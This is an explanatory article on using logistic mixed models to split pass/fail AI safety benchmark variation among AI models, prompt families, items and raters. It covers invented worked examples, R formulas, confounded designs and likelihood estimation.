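# Logistic Mixed Models for Dividing Pass/Fail Benchmark Variation among AI Models, Items and Raters

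## Pass/fail safety evaluations and the logistic mixed model

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model handles requests that call for caution, such as requests for help making a weapon. Evaluators send the AI model a set of prompts, and a rater, who may be a person or an AI judge, labels each response safe or unsafe. The main result is usually a failure rate, the percentage of judgements that a response was unsafe. A logistic mixed model is a regression for yes/no outcomes like these. Analysts use it to estimate how much of the variation in the judgements comes from differences between AI models, how much from prompts and how much from raters.

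### The table behind a failure rate

The raw material is a table with one row per judgement. Take an invented evaluation of two AI models, A and B, on ten items, an item being one test prompt. Items 1 to 5 ask the AI model to play a character, and items 6 to 10 ask for something harmful outright. Each of these groups is a prompt family. Both AI models answer every item once, and two raters judge every response, which makes 40 rows. Ten of them might look like this, with 1 for a failure (an unsafe response) and 0 for a pass:

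| AI model | Prompt family | Item | Rater | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | role-play | 2 | Rater 1 | 1 |
| A | role-play | 2 | Rater 2 | 1 |
| B | role-play | 2 | Rater 1 | 1 |
| B | role-play | 2 | Rater 2 | 1 |
| A | role-play | 4 | Rater 1 | 1 |
| A | role-play | 4 | Rater 2 | 0 |
| B | role-play | 4 | Rater 1 | 0 |
| B | role-play | 4 | Rater 2 | 1 |
| A | direct request | 7 | Rater 1 | 0 |
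| A | direct request | 7 | Rater 2 | 0 |

Many evaluators store results in a more compact form. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, uses a grid with AI models as rows and items as columns. Results from red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output) fit this grid well, with "safe" or "unsafe" in each cell. But the grid has only one cell for each pairing of AI model and item, so it can't record both ratings when two raters disagree, as the long table does for item 4 above.

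Suppose that 6 of the 40 judgements are failures, a rate of 15%. Very different evaluations produce that number:

| Failures | AI model B is unsafe | Two items are hard | Rater 2 is strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judgements | 6 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| AI model A | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| AI model B | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Rater 1 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Rater 2 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
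| Items with any failure | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

A "hard" item here is one that tends to draw unsafe responses. A developer who knows only the 15% cannot tell whether to retrain AI model B, study items 2 and 4, or rewrite the instructions for raters. The number is also a poor guide to the next evaluation, because if someone as lenient as Rater 1 replaced Rater 2, the failure rate in the last column would drop to zero without any change in either AI model.

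Simple counts are enough to distinguish these invented cases because every rater judged every response. In real evaluations, raters often judge only some of the responses. If the strict rater judged mostly AI model B, the counts would make B look unsafe, and only an analysis that estimates the rater and model effects together could begin to separate them.

### Log-odds and logistic regression

Adding effects as percentages can produce impossible failure rates. If a strict rater raises the failure rate by ten percentage points, an item that already fails 95% of the time ends up at 105%. Statisticians avoid this by working with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of failing divided by the probability of passing. A failure rate of 15% gives odds of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, and log-odds of −1.73, and a rate of 50% gives log-odds of zero. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so any sum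 of effects converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a failure rate of 2% to 5%, 15% to 32% and 50% to 73%.

Logistic regression is a linear equation for the log-odds. The simplest useful version for the table is

log-odds of failing = β₀ + β₁ × B

where B equals 1 in rows from AI model B and 0 in rows from AI model A. If A had failed 2 of its 20 judgements and B had failed 4, then β₀ would be −2.20, the log-odds that go with 10%, and β₁ would be 0.81, the step from there to 20%.

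### Fixed and random effects

In that equation β₁ is a fixed effect. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, define fixed effects as effects assumed to stay constant from one experiment to another. Random effects belong to units that a repeat of the experiment would draw afresh. Item 2 in the table is such a unit, because nobody has a particular interest in that prompt and the evaluators could have written a different one. A mixed model, meaning a regression with both fixed and random effects, therefore gives item 2 a deviation from the average item and treats the ten deviations as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. It mainly estimates the variance of that distribution, called the variance component for items.

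To interpret the size of a variance component, suppose that the one for items is 2.25, a standard deviation of 1.5, and that an average item fails 15% of the time. An item one standard deviation harder than average then fails 44% of the time, and an item one standard deviation easier fails 4% of the time. If the variance component for raters is only 0.1, a rater one standard deviation stricter than average fails the average item 19% of the time, and a rater one standard deviation more lenient fails it 11% of the time. With these variance components, the choice of items is a much greater concern than the choice of raters. The full equation has a term for each column of the table.

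Whether to treat a column as fixed or random depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Two named candidates for release are naturally fixed, because the question is about those two and two values provide almost no information about a variance. Twenty AI models that represent the current field are better treated as random. An AI judge that will score every future run could also reasonably be fixed, because its strictness is part of the test.

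The columns also differ in how they combine. AI models and items are crossed, because both AI models answer all ten items. Items are nested in prompt families, because item 2 occurs only among the role-play prompts. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, noted that general treatments of mixed models had tended to cover only nesting, and showed how to fit crossed effects with free software, from a table with one row per response. Crossing can be incomplete. The Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark whose grid of 72 AI models by 1,055 problems is 88.8% full because older AI models were tested on earlier, shorter problem sets. A mixed model can use the rows that exist, but the gaps are not random, because the AI models with complete records are newer and mostly more capable.

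### Why ordinary intervals come out too narrow

Ordinary logistic regression treats the 40 rows as 40 separate pieces of evidence. Barr and colleagues use an invented test of two cat-food recipes to explain why this is a problem. A manufacturer records 56 meals over 28 days, all eaten by the same seven cats. The cats eat more of recipe 2, and a standard test gives a *p*-value of 0.09. But a greedy cat eats a lot at every meal, so its eighth meal adds much less information than a new cat's first meal would.

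The invented safety evaluation has the same structure. If the 40 judgements were independent, the standard error of the 15% failure rate (roughly, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) would be √(0.15 × 0.85 / 40), or 5.6 percentage points. In the case with two hard items, the failure rate is 100% for item 2, 50% for item 4 and zero for the other eight. The average of ten rates that vary this much has a standard error of 10.7 points, nearly twice as large. In the strict-rater case, the two raters have failure rates of 0% and 30%, which implies a standard error of 15 points for anyone who wants to know what other raters would have said. That figure is a rough guess because it comes from only two raters, and more judgements from the same two people would hardly reduce the error.

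Barr and colleagues also point out an advantage of repetition. Since each cat tries both recipes, the analyst can subtract its general appetite and compare the recipes more precisely. Similarly, comparing AI models A and B on the same ten items can be more precise once the analysis accounts for item difficulty. Intervals calculated as if rows were independent are too narrow for statements about new items and new raters, but they can be too wide for a comparison on shared items.

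### Rasch, Clark and Cronbach

All the components of the logistic mixed model are older than AI evaluation. The link between log-odds and test items comes from Georg Rasch, a Danish statistician who analysed intelligence tests. His *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis* models the odds that a person answers an item correctly as the person's ability ξ times the item's easiness ε. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum of a person term and an item term, which is a logistic regression. Rasch also assumed that answers are independent once ability and easiness are given. Under this assumption, answers in real test data are strongly correlated because people differ in ability.

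The product form lets an analyst compare two items without knowing anyone's ability. Suppose a person answers exactly one of items *i* and *j* correctly. The two ways in which this can happen have the probabilities

- *i* right and *j* wrong: ξεᵢ / [(1 + ξεᵢ)(1 + ξεⱼ)]
- *j* right and *i* wrong: ξεⱼ / [(1 + ξεᵢ)(1 + ξεⱼ)]

Ability and the denominator cancel, so the chance that item *i* was the one answered correctly is εᵢ/(εᵢ + εⱼ). If *i* is three times as easy as *j*, that chance is 75% whatever the test-taker's ability.

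This separation was Rasch's main aim. Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, called any assumption about populations superfluous for comparing persons or tests. A mixed model keeps the sum but adds a population assumption, that the deviations follow a normal distribution. This assumption may be wrong, but it lets the analyst draw conclusions about items that nobody has written yet, which comparisons among existing items do not allow.

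The case for treating items as a sample comes from the study of language. Psychologists who studied language had long treated their participants as a sample of people but treated the words they showed them as if no other words existed. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Barr and colleagues recount the argument that words and sentences have idiosyncrasies just as participants do, and that an analysis has to account for both. Baayen and colleagues point out that a finite vocabulary combines into an unlimited number of sentences, so any set of test sentences can only be a sample. This reasoning also applies directly to prompts.

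Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments and found that treating only participants or only items as a random factor could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Clark proposed combining separate analyses by participants and by items into a single conservative test. The crossed mixed model of Baayen and colleagues accounts for variation across both participants and items in one regression.

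The practice of treating raters as a source of variation came from educational and psychological testing. According to *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020), most researchers date generalizability theory to a 1972 book by Lee Cronbach and three co-authors, although the work behind it was mostly done in the 1960s. Earlier test theory had lumped all sources of error together. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) describes how the new theory split a score into components for the person, the test form, the occasion and the tester, each with its own variance.

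One of their examples is close in design to a safety evaluation. Two interviewers each spoke with 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. Differences between survivors had a variance of 1.84, and differences in the raters' overall strictness contributed 0.21. The combination of survivor and interviewer was a large source of error, at 1.82, because the two interviewers drew out different information from the same person. Training the raters would therefore have addressed the wrong problem. The calculation assumes that effects add up on the numerical scale of the anxiety scores, but pass/fail judgements need the log-odds scale.

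### HiBayES and NIST AI 800-3

Two government bodies brought the approach to AI evaluation. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe *HiBayES*, a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for evaluation data that come in layers, with repeated attempts within items, items within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. They call analyses that ignore these layers "flat". Their regressions use partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the average of its neighbours. This is meant to keep estimates stable when a group has fewer than about 20 data points, which is common when a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

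In one example, the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items. Pooling all the items would give an overall score of about 78%, close to the reasoning score, because there were about five times as many reasoning items. The layered analysis puts the overall score midway between the two domain scores, with an interval wide enough to include both.

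Luettgau and colleagues also report that conventional standard errors were much narrower than their own intervals for each domain, and they warn of overconfidence. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares a single standard error with a 95% interval. For the coding score, two standard errors either side gives a range of 44% to 50%, close to their interval of 44% to 49%. The domain estimates had no clustering to correct, because there was one response per item and the model had no term for items.

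Their data on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, support the point better. AI models attempted each task about ten times, and on most tasks they either always succeeded or always failed. Ten attempts with the same result give little more information than one, so an analysis that treats them as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3). *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox* applies mixed models to simulated data and to 22 AI models on three benchmarks. It separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions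 similar to those.

Whether an interval is too narrow depends on which accuracy it is meant to estimate. In the invented evaluation with two hard items, the standard error of 10.7 points applies to the wider population of items like these ten. For these ten alone, the uncertainty is much smaller and comes chiefly from whether the AI models would respond, and the raters judge, the same way a second time. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, shows how this distinction affects results on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of science questions. The common practice of dividing the standard deviation across questions by the square root of the number of questions gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of AI models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not in the wider population of questions. Of the methods compared,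 the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions about the data. NIST reports this gain only for well-specified mixed models and calls the method one promising approach among several.

Safety evaluators will usually want the generalized quantity, since users and attackers are not limited to a benchmark's prompts. But it covers only items similar to those in the test. The Stanford AIMS Lab warns that an AI model with a perfect safety score today may fail tomorrow against a new kind of attack, which would lie outside the population that the items represent. The worked examples from both institutes use capability questions with known answers, which do not require a rater's judgement. A safety evaluation usually does, so its mixed model needs a rater term that those examples lack.

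## Writing the model with separate terms for AI model, prompt family, item and rater

The simplest mixed models in safety research have a single random effect. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which compares answers to safety benchmarks across search settings, modalities and repeated runs, uses one deviation per prompt. This term is written `(1 | prompt_ID)` in R, and it raises or lowers the log-odds in every row with the same prompt. It accounts for repeated answers to one prompt but gives no estimate of how much AI models or raters contribute to the variation, because each source needs its own term.

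### Four main effects

Take an invented evaluation of 12 AI models on 200 items, which belong to ten prompt families of 20 items each. Every AI model answers every item once, and the same three raters judge every response, so there are 2,400 responses and 7,200 judgements. A first version of the equation is

log-odds of failing = β₀ + AI model + prompt family + item + rater

The intercept β₀ is −3, which corresponds to a failure rate of 4.7% when an average AI model answers an average item from an average family and an average rater judges the response. Every other term is a deviation from this intercept.

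The AI model term is one AI model's tendency to fail more or less often than the others across the whole test. The family term is how readily a typical AI model fails on one kind of request, such as role-play, and the item term is how far a prompt differs from its family's average. The rater term is how strict a rater is. Suppose AI model C has a deviation of +0.8, the role-play family +1.0, item 4 in that family +1.5 and Rater 2 +0.6. The log-odds are then −3 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 1.5 + 0.6 = 0.9, which gives a 71% chance that Rater 2 will label C's answer to item 4 unsafe.

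An equation with only these terms rests on the strong assumption that any two AI models differ by the same amount on every item. If C's deviation is 0.8 higher than D's, then C's log-odds of failing are 0.8 higher than D's on each of the 200 items. The equation therefore cannot represent an AI model that is safe in general but particularly weak against role-play.

### Four interactions

Interaction terms remove that restriction. An AI model × family term allows C to do better or worse on role-play than its overall safety and the difficulty of role-play for all the AI models would predict. If C's developer trained it against role-play attacks, its deviation there might be −0.7, lowering the log-odds in the example to 0.2 and the probability to 55%. An AI model × item term does the same for a single prompt. If C has learned to recognise item 4, a further deviation of −1.0 lowers the probability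 to 31%.

The other two interactions involve raters. A rater × item term allows for cases such as a rater trained as a chemist who is stricter than usual about responses to one chemistry prompt, whichever AI model wrote them. A rater × AI model term allows for a rater who is lenient towards one AI model's style of writing. Such leniency is a particular concern when an AI judge scores a closely related model. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusions, used a judge that shared a base architecture with one of the chatbots, so it reports robustness checks.

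Some evaluations also need a rater × family term. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six AI judges assess the same responses. The judges agreed fairly closely on violence and related harms, but on prompts about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 differed from the other judges by labelling most responses unsafe. A single strictness value for Haiku would be too high for one group of prompts or too low for the other.

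The table below lists the variance components of the invented evaluation. The last two columns show the result of applying one deviation at a time to the average failure rate of 4.7%.

| Term | Number of levels | Variance | Standard deviation | Failure rate at −1 SD | Failure rate at +1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 12 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Prompt family | 10 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.8% | 11.9% |
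| Item within family | 200 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.1% | 18.2% |
| Rater | 3 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 2.7% | 8.3% |
| AI model × family | 120 | 0.49 | 0.7 | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| AI model × item | 2,400 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| Rater × item | 600 | 0 | 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Rater × AI model | 36 | 0 | 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The two zeros mean that the raters differ only in overall strictness. Across many evaluations with these variances, the overall failure rate would average about 16%, well above 4.7%, because deviations can raise a low rate much further than they can lower it.

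### The formula in lme4 and brms

Two R packages, lme4 and brms, use the same notation for random effects. For the full equation it is

```r
f <- fail ~ 1 + (1 | ai_model) + (1 | prompt_family) + (1 | item) +
  (1 | rater) + (1 | ai_model:prompt_family) + (1 | ai_model:item) +
  (1 | rater:item) + (1 | rater:ai_model)

glmer(f, data = judgements, family = binomial)      # lme4
brm(f, data = judgements, family = bernoulli())     # brms
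```

The `1` at the start is the intercept, and a colon marks a combination, so `ai_model:item` has one level for each of the 2,400 pairings. No two items in the table can share a label. If every family has an item called "4", the software will treat ten unrelated prompts as one item. The analyst should then either relabel the items or write `prompt_family:item` wherever the formula has `item`.

The brms package is Bayesian, so it also needs a prior distribution for each standard deviation. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations, uses the positive half of a Student *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 2.5. That prior favours modest standard deviations without ruling out large ones.

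Analysts also differ in what they call an item, and the choice changes what the item variance means. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studies AI judges on a safety benchmark and counts each pair of prompt and response as an item. With 36 prompts and four AI models, this gives 141 items after three refusals are removed. These items can differ because one prompt is harder, because a less safe AI model answered it, or because that AI model has a weakness for that prompt. In the invented evaluation, the equivalent variance would be 0.64 + 1.00 + 2.25 + 0.49 + 1.00 = 5.38, more than twice the item component of 2.25.

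### What the equation assumes

Write *u* for a random effect, *k* for a term such as "item", *j* for a level of that term such as item 4, and *n* for a row of the table. The assumptions are

- *u*ₖⱼ ~ Normal(0, σₖ²), independently for every level *j* of every term *k*
- *y*ₙ ~ Bernoulli(*p*ₙ), independently for every row *n* once the *u*'s are given

where *y*ₙ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and *p*ₙ is the probability that corresponds to the log-odds in the equation.

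Fixing the mean at zero does not restrict the model, because the intercept includes any shift common to all levels. The normal distribution, however, limits how the effects can be spread. With a standard deviation of 1.5, about two thirds of items should lie within 1.5 of their family's average, and only one in 20 should lie more than 2.9 away.

Each term also has one variance for all its levels, so items in the role-play family are assumed to vary in difficulty as much as items in any other family. NIST gives a counterexample in which AI models scored about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables of data and one about formal fallacies, but the questions about tables varied more in difficulty.

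The model assumes that effects are independent both within and between terms. Within the item term, knowing that item 4 is harder than the rest of its family should not help predict item 5's difficulty. Two AI models that one developer built from the same base would violate the same assumption for the AI model term. Between terms, an AI model with poor overall safety should be no more likely than a safe one to have a particular weakness on role-play prompts.

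The last assumption is that, given all the effects, each judgement is an independent pass/fail draw. For three judgements of one response, this is plausible only because the equation has an AI model × item term. If the response contains working instructions for a weapon, all three raters will tend to label it unsafe, and without that term their agreement would be attributed to chance.

### Which comparisons separate the terms

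Under these assumptions, two judgements have related log-odds only if they share a level of some term, and their covariance is the sum of the variance components they share. Nobody observes log-odds directly, but the software can infer the covariances from how often different pairs of judgements fail together. For pairs of judgements by different raters, the invented evaluation has these covariances:

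| What the two judgements share | Components in common | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | AI model | 0.64 |
| Family | family | 1.00 |
| AI model and family | AI model, family, AI model × family | 2.13 |
| Item, and therefore family | family, item | 3.25 |
| AI model and item, and therefore family | AI model, family, item, AI model × family, AI model × item | 5.38 |

Subtraction then gives the variance components. The item variance is 3.25 − 1.00 = 2.25, the AI model × family variance is 2.13 − 0.64 − 1.00 = 0.49, and the AI model × item variance is 5.38 − 2.13 − 2.25 = 1.00. Pairs that share only a rater have a covariance of 0.36, which is the rater variance. Pairs that share a rater and an item but come from different AI models have a covariance of 1.00 + 2.25 + 0.36 = 3.61, and any excess would be rater × item variance.

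*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that an analyst can distinguish two variance components only if some pairs of judgements share a level of one grouping but not of the other. The formal version uses a square table for each term, with a row and a column for every judgement and a 1 wherever two judgements share a level. If no term's table is a weighted sum of the other terms' tables, the design can separate all the components. If two terms have identical tables, moving variance from one to the other leaves every covariance unchanged, so no amount of data of that kind can show which split is right.

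This rule explains why an evaluation with a single AI judge cannot detect favouritism. With only one judge, any two judgements of the same AI model also share the same combination of rater and AI model, so if the judge is lenient towards AI models related to it, those models look safer. The judge's general strictness cannot be detected either, because it is present in every row and becomes part of the intercept.

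Complete crossing of all the factors is sufficient to separate the terms, but not necessary. Hardy and colleagues analysed 54 AI models on nine agent benchmarks with 13 scaffolds, a scaffold being the software that gives an AI model tools and manages its steps. Eleven of the scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark, and the data cannot separate the general quality of such a scaffold from its suitability for that benchmark. However, one shared scaffold covered eight benchmarks, another linked the ninth to the rest, and nine AI models appeared on every benchmark, so the different components still had different patterns of sharing.

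But this separation is weak because it depends on so few shared scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 0.79 for scaffolds, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 1.74, so scaffolds could matter very little or a great deal. They also warn that a Bayesian analysis will return an estimate for a component even when the data contain little information about it, because the estimate then relies on the prior. Getting an estimate therefore doesn't show that the design could support it.

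### When each prompt family has its own rater

Suppose the evaluators replace the three raters with ten specialists, one for each family, so that a chemist judges the chemical weapons prompts and a lawyer judges the fraud prompts. Two judgements then share a rater exactly when they share a family, so the tables for the family and rater terms are identical.

When each prompt family has its own rater, the data determine only the sum of the family and rater variances, 1.00 + 0.36 = 1.36. A family variance of 1.36 with no differences between raters would fit as well as a rater variance of 1.36 with no differences between families. The interactions are also confounded, because rater × AI model has the same levels as AI model × family, and rater × item has the same levels as item. If 30% of the chemistry responses fail, the evaluators cannot tell whether the AI models are dangerous on chemistry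 or the chemist rating them is strict.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) uses 12 versions of the instructions for an AI judge, with three wordings for each of four kinds. In a supplementary experiment, Claude Sonnet 4-6 received the first two wordings of the claim-by-claim instructions, MiniMax M2 received the first two wordings of the overall-assessment instructions, and GLM-5 received the third wording of every kind. GLM-5 labelled 14.2% of responses harmful, MiniMax M2 8.6% and Sonnet 7.9%. GLM-5 therefore looks like the strictest judge and Sonnet the most lenient, but this comparison can be misleading because the judges received different instructions.

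The main experiment allows a fairer comparison because Sonnet used all 12 versions there. Averaged over the six AI models tested, Sonnet's rate is about 17% with the third wordings, which GLM-5 had received, and about 12% with the wordings MiniMax M2 had received. Sonnet was therefore stricter than both other judges when given the same instructions, and the order in the supplementary experiment came from the wordings. Zhang calls the supplementary experiment partially confounded and recommends a fully crossed design.

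Evaluators with specialist raters can get much of the benefit more cheaply by having each specialist judge most of one family and a shared sample of responses from the others. Some pairs of judgements will then come from the same family but different raters. The chemist may be a poor judge of fraud, though, and a large rater × family variance in the shared sample would be a sign of that.

### When each AI model answers an item only once

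AI models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In the invented evaluation, each AI model answers each item only once, so the AI model × item variance of 1.00 combines lasting weaknesses on particular prompts with chance variation in the single response.

Suppose that lasting weaknesses account for 0.60 and luck for 0.40. Two judgements of C's answer to item 4 share both, so their covariance is 5.38, as it would be with any other split. If C answers item 4 a second time, judgements of the two different answers share only the lasting part, and their covariance is 4.98. The difference of 0.40 is the variance due to luck. With repeated answers, the formula needs an extra term, `(1 | ai_model:item:response)`, with a separate label for each response.

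This separation helps a developer decide whether to study item 4 and train against it. Doing so makes sense if C has a lasting weakness on that item. If C was unlucky, it may pass item 4 next time and fail other prompts that it had passed by luck.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the same difficulty in tests where people work with an AI assistant. Each person sees only one sample of the assistant's behaviour on each task, so the test cannot separate the assistant's randomness from the remaining error. Setting the AI model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero does not solve the problem. Messing points out that the AI model then gives its most likely continuation even when another was nearly as likely, which hides the variation that users would see at normal settings.

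### When each response has only one rater

Evaluators often save money by sending each response to one rater. If that rater scores all 12 AI models' responses to an item, the rater × item term has the same levels as the item term. If raters in the invented evaluation disagreed about particular items with a variance of 0.50, the evaluators would estimate an item variance of 2.75 and no disagreement, and would conclude that their prompts vary more in difficulty than they do.

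Assigning responses to raters at random is somewhat better. Rater 1 might judge A's and C's answers to item 4 while Rater 2 judges B's and D's, so some pairs of answers share an item but not a rater. In principle, this separates the rater × item term from the item term. But the evidence is indirect because no two raters see the same response, so any difference between their verdicts could also come from differences between the AI models' answers.

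A single rater per response also leaves only one row for each combination of AI model and item. The AI model × item variance then cannot be distinguished from the latent residual, the fixed variance of about 3.29 that the logistic distribution gives to a single pass/fail outcome. By a standard approximation, leaving out this row-level term when its variance is 1.00 shrinks all the other components by about a quarter, so the AI model variance of 0.64 would appear as roughly 0.48.

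Hardy and colleagues tried adding a term for the combination of task, AI model and scaffold, although their data rarely have more than one attempt per combination. Their reliability estimates hardly changed. This is reassuring about those estimates, but it does not show how large the interaction is.

A rater may object to AI model C's answer to item 4 without being strict about item 4 or C in general. Even three raters per response are not enough to separate this rater × AI model × item effect from chance, because each combination has only one row of data. The same rater has to judge the same response more than once for that.

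Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asked AI judges to score each response three times for this purpose. Initially, 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies of earlier replies, because the service that passed requests to the judges had stored those replies and returned them. An analyst who missed this would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

### Fixed or random AI models and raters

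The examples of release candidates and permanent AI judges show that the choice between fixed and random depends on the claim. Fixing the AI models means replacing `(1 | ai_model)` with `ai_model` in the formula. The software then estimates a separate value for each AI model, without pulling it towards the average, and no longer estimates an AI model variance to compare with the other components. *Lost in Delusion* fixes the AI models and uses random effects for user personas and conversations. An interaction between a fixed factor and a random one usually stays random, because a new sample of items would bring new combinations.

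Whether to treat raters as fixed or random is more disputed. Messing treats items and prompt wordings as random and AI judges as fixed, arguing that researchers choose judges deliberately and seldom want to generalise to a population of them. *Quality Without Usefulness* also treats the judge as fixed and items as random. Messing's error formula nevertheless includes a term for new judges, which makes the 95% intervals too wide for a fixed panel. In simulations, they contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time.

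Kishore's (2026) tutorial on AI raters, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows the size of the effect most clearly. It simulates scores for 120 written requests by learners of English. Three AI raters score each request from 0 to 5 using four wordings of the instructions. The aim is to rank the requests, and ranking reliability is the share of variance in the requests' average scores that reflects lasting differences between them.

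Differences between requests have a variance of 1.089. With one score for each combination of rater and wording, the errors that can change the ranking add up to 0.079. Most of that, 0.154 / 3 = 0.051, comes from AI raters who disagree about particular requests. The calculation with random raters is

1.089 / (1.089 + 0.079) = 0.93

If the three AI raters are fixed, their average opinion of a request is what the evaluation sets out to measure. The 0.051 therefore moves from the error to the lasting differences:

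(1.089 + 0.051) / (1.089 + 0.051 + 0.028) = 0.98

Absolute reliability, which also counts errors that move all scores together, rises from .90 to .96, even though no score has changed. The higher figures are correct for the narrower claim that the averages reflect the judgments of these three AI raters. The lower figures apply to the judgments other capable AI raters would make. Kishore advises authors to state which claim they are making.

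In safety evaluations, a company that will use the same three AI judges for every release can treat them as fixed when it compares one release with the next. It should treat them as random if it wants to tell a regulator that the responses are safe, because the regulator may use different judges. A developer can also update a judge without notice, and a claim about the original judges then no longer describes the one in use.

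To treat raters as random, an analyst must define the population they represent. Anand calculated the upper limit on ranking reliability for a single AI judge with unlimited items on MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions. The limit was 0.600 when the population included all nine judges in the study and 0.798 when it included only the six current ones. The other three were a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a copy of an existing judge from a different provider. Few evaluators would use those three, so the higher figure is probably more useful, but analysts cannot determine from the data alone which judges belong in the population.

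The number of levels also matters, because a variance estimated from only a few levels is imprecise. Kishore estimates the variance in strictness between three AI raters at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore recommends reporting these intervals and considering either a Bayesian analysis or treating the raters as fixed and making a narrower claim. The invented safety evaluation treats its 12 AI models, ten families, 200 items and three raters all as random. Its rater variance of 0.36 is known only because the example is invented. An evaluator with three real raters would have an estimate about as imprecise as Kishore's.

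## Estimating variance components from pass/fail data

The standard methods for estimating variances from pass/fail data all start from the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed table averaged over all possible values of the random effects.

### The marginal likelihood

Suppose items are the only source of variation, with the intercept of −3 and the item variance of 2.25 from the invented evaluation. Two AI models each answer the same item once, and both fail. For an item with deviation *u*, each model would fail with probability *p*(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(3−*u*)), and both would fail with probability *p*(*u*)². Because *u* is unknown, the likelihood is the average of *p*(*u*)² over the normal distribution of item deviations, which is about 2.5%. If the overall failure rate were the same 9.7% but items did not differ, both models would fail only 0.9% of the time. A table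 with many double failures therefore has a higher likelihood at an item variance of 2.25 than at zero. Maximum likelihood, the usual approach outside Bayesian statistics, searches for the intercept and variances that make the observed table most probable.

With all the terms included, the marginal likelihood is

L(β₀, σ²) = ∫ [ ∏ₙ *p*ₙ^*y*ₙ (1 − *p*ₙ)^(1−*y*ₙ) ] × [ ∏ₖⱼ φ(*u*ₖⱼ; σₖ²) ] d*u*

The first bracket is the probability of the outcomes *y*ₙ given the random effects. The second is the probability density of those effects, where φ is the normal density with mean zero and variance σₖ². The integral is over all the random effects at once, and the invented evaluation has 3,381 of them, including 2,400 for the combinations of AI model and item.

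If items were the only random effect, this integral would be easy. The judgements of each item would depend only on that item's deviation, so the software could solve 200 one-dimensional integrals and multiply the results. If the items were nested in families, the integral would still split into ten separate pieces, one for each family. Crossing items with AI models prevents this split, because each AI model's deviation affects its answers to all 200 items. The software could still treat each item separately by holding the 12 AI model deviations fixed, but it would have to repeat this for every combination of their values, and trying only ten values of each would take 10¹² repetitions.

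The number of dimensions in the integral grows quickly with the data. In *Consistent and Scalable Composite Likelihood Estimation of Probit Models*, Bellio, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) analysed about five million observations from the clothing company Stitch Fix, in which customers were crossed with items. The integral for those data would have more than 700,000 dimensions, so practical methods approximate it or avoid calculating it.

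### Penalized quasi-likelihood

Breslow and Clayton's penalized quasi-likelihood, published in 1993, turns the problem into a series of linear regressions. It starts from a guess at each row's log-odds η and failure probability *p*, and replaces the outcome *y* with a working value

*z* = η + (*y* − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

Fitting a linear mixed model to the working values, with weights *p*(1 − *p*), gives new log-odds, and the cycle repeats until the estimates converge. The analyst supplies the data table and model formula and gets back the intercept, the variances and a predicted deviation for each level.

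The linear step treats the working values as roughly normal, which fits poorly when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 4.7%, the only possible values are −4.1 for a pass and 18.1 for a failure. Averages over many judgements are close enough to normal that this matters little, but the method tends to underestimate the variance when a level has only a few judgements.

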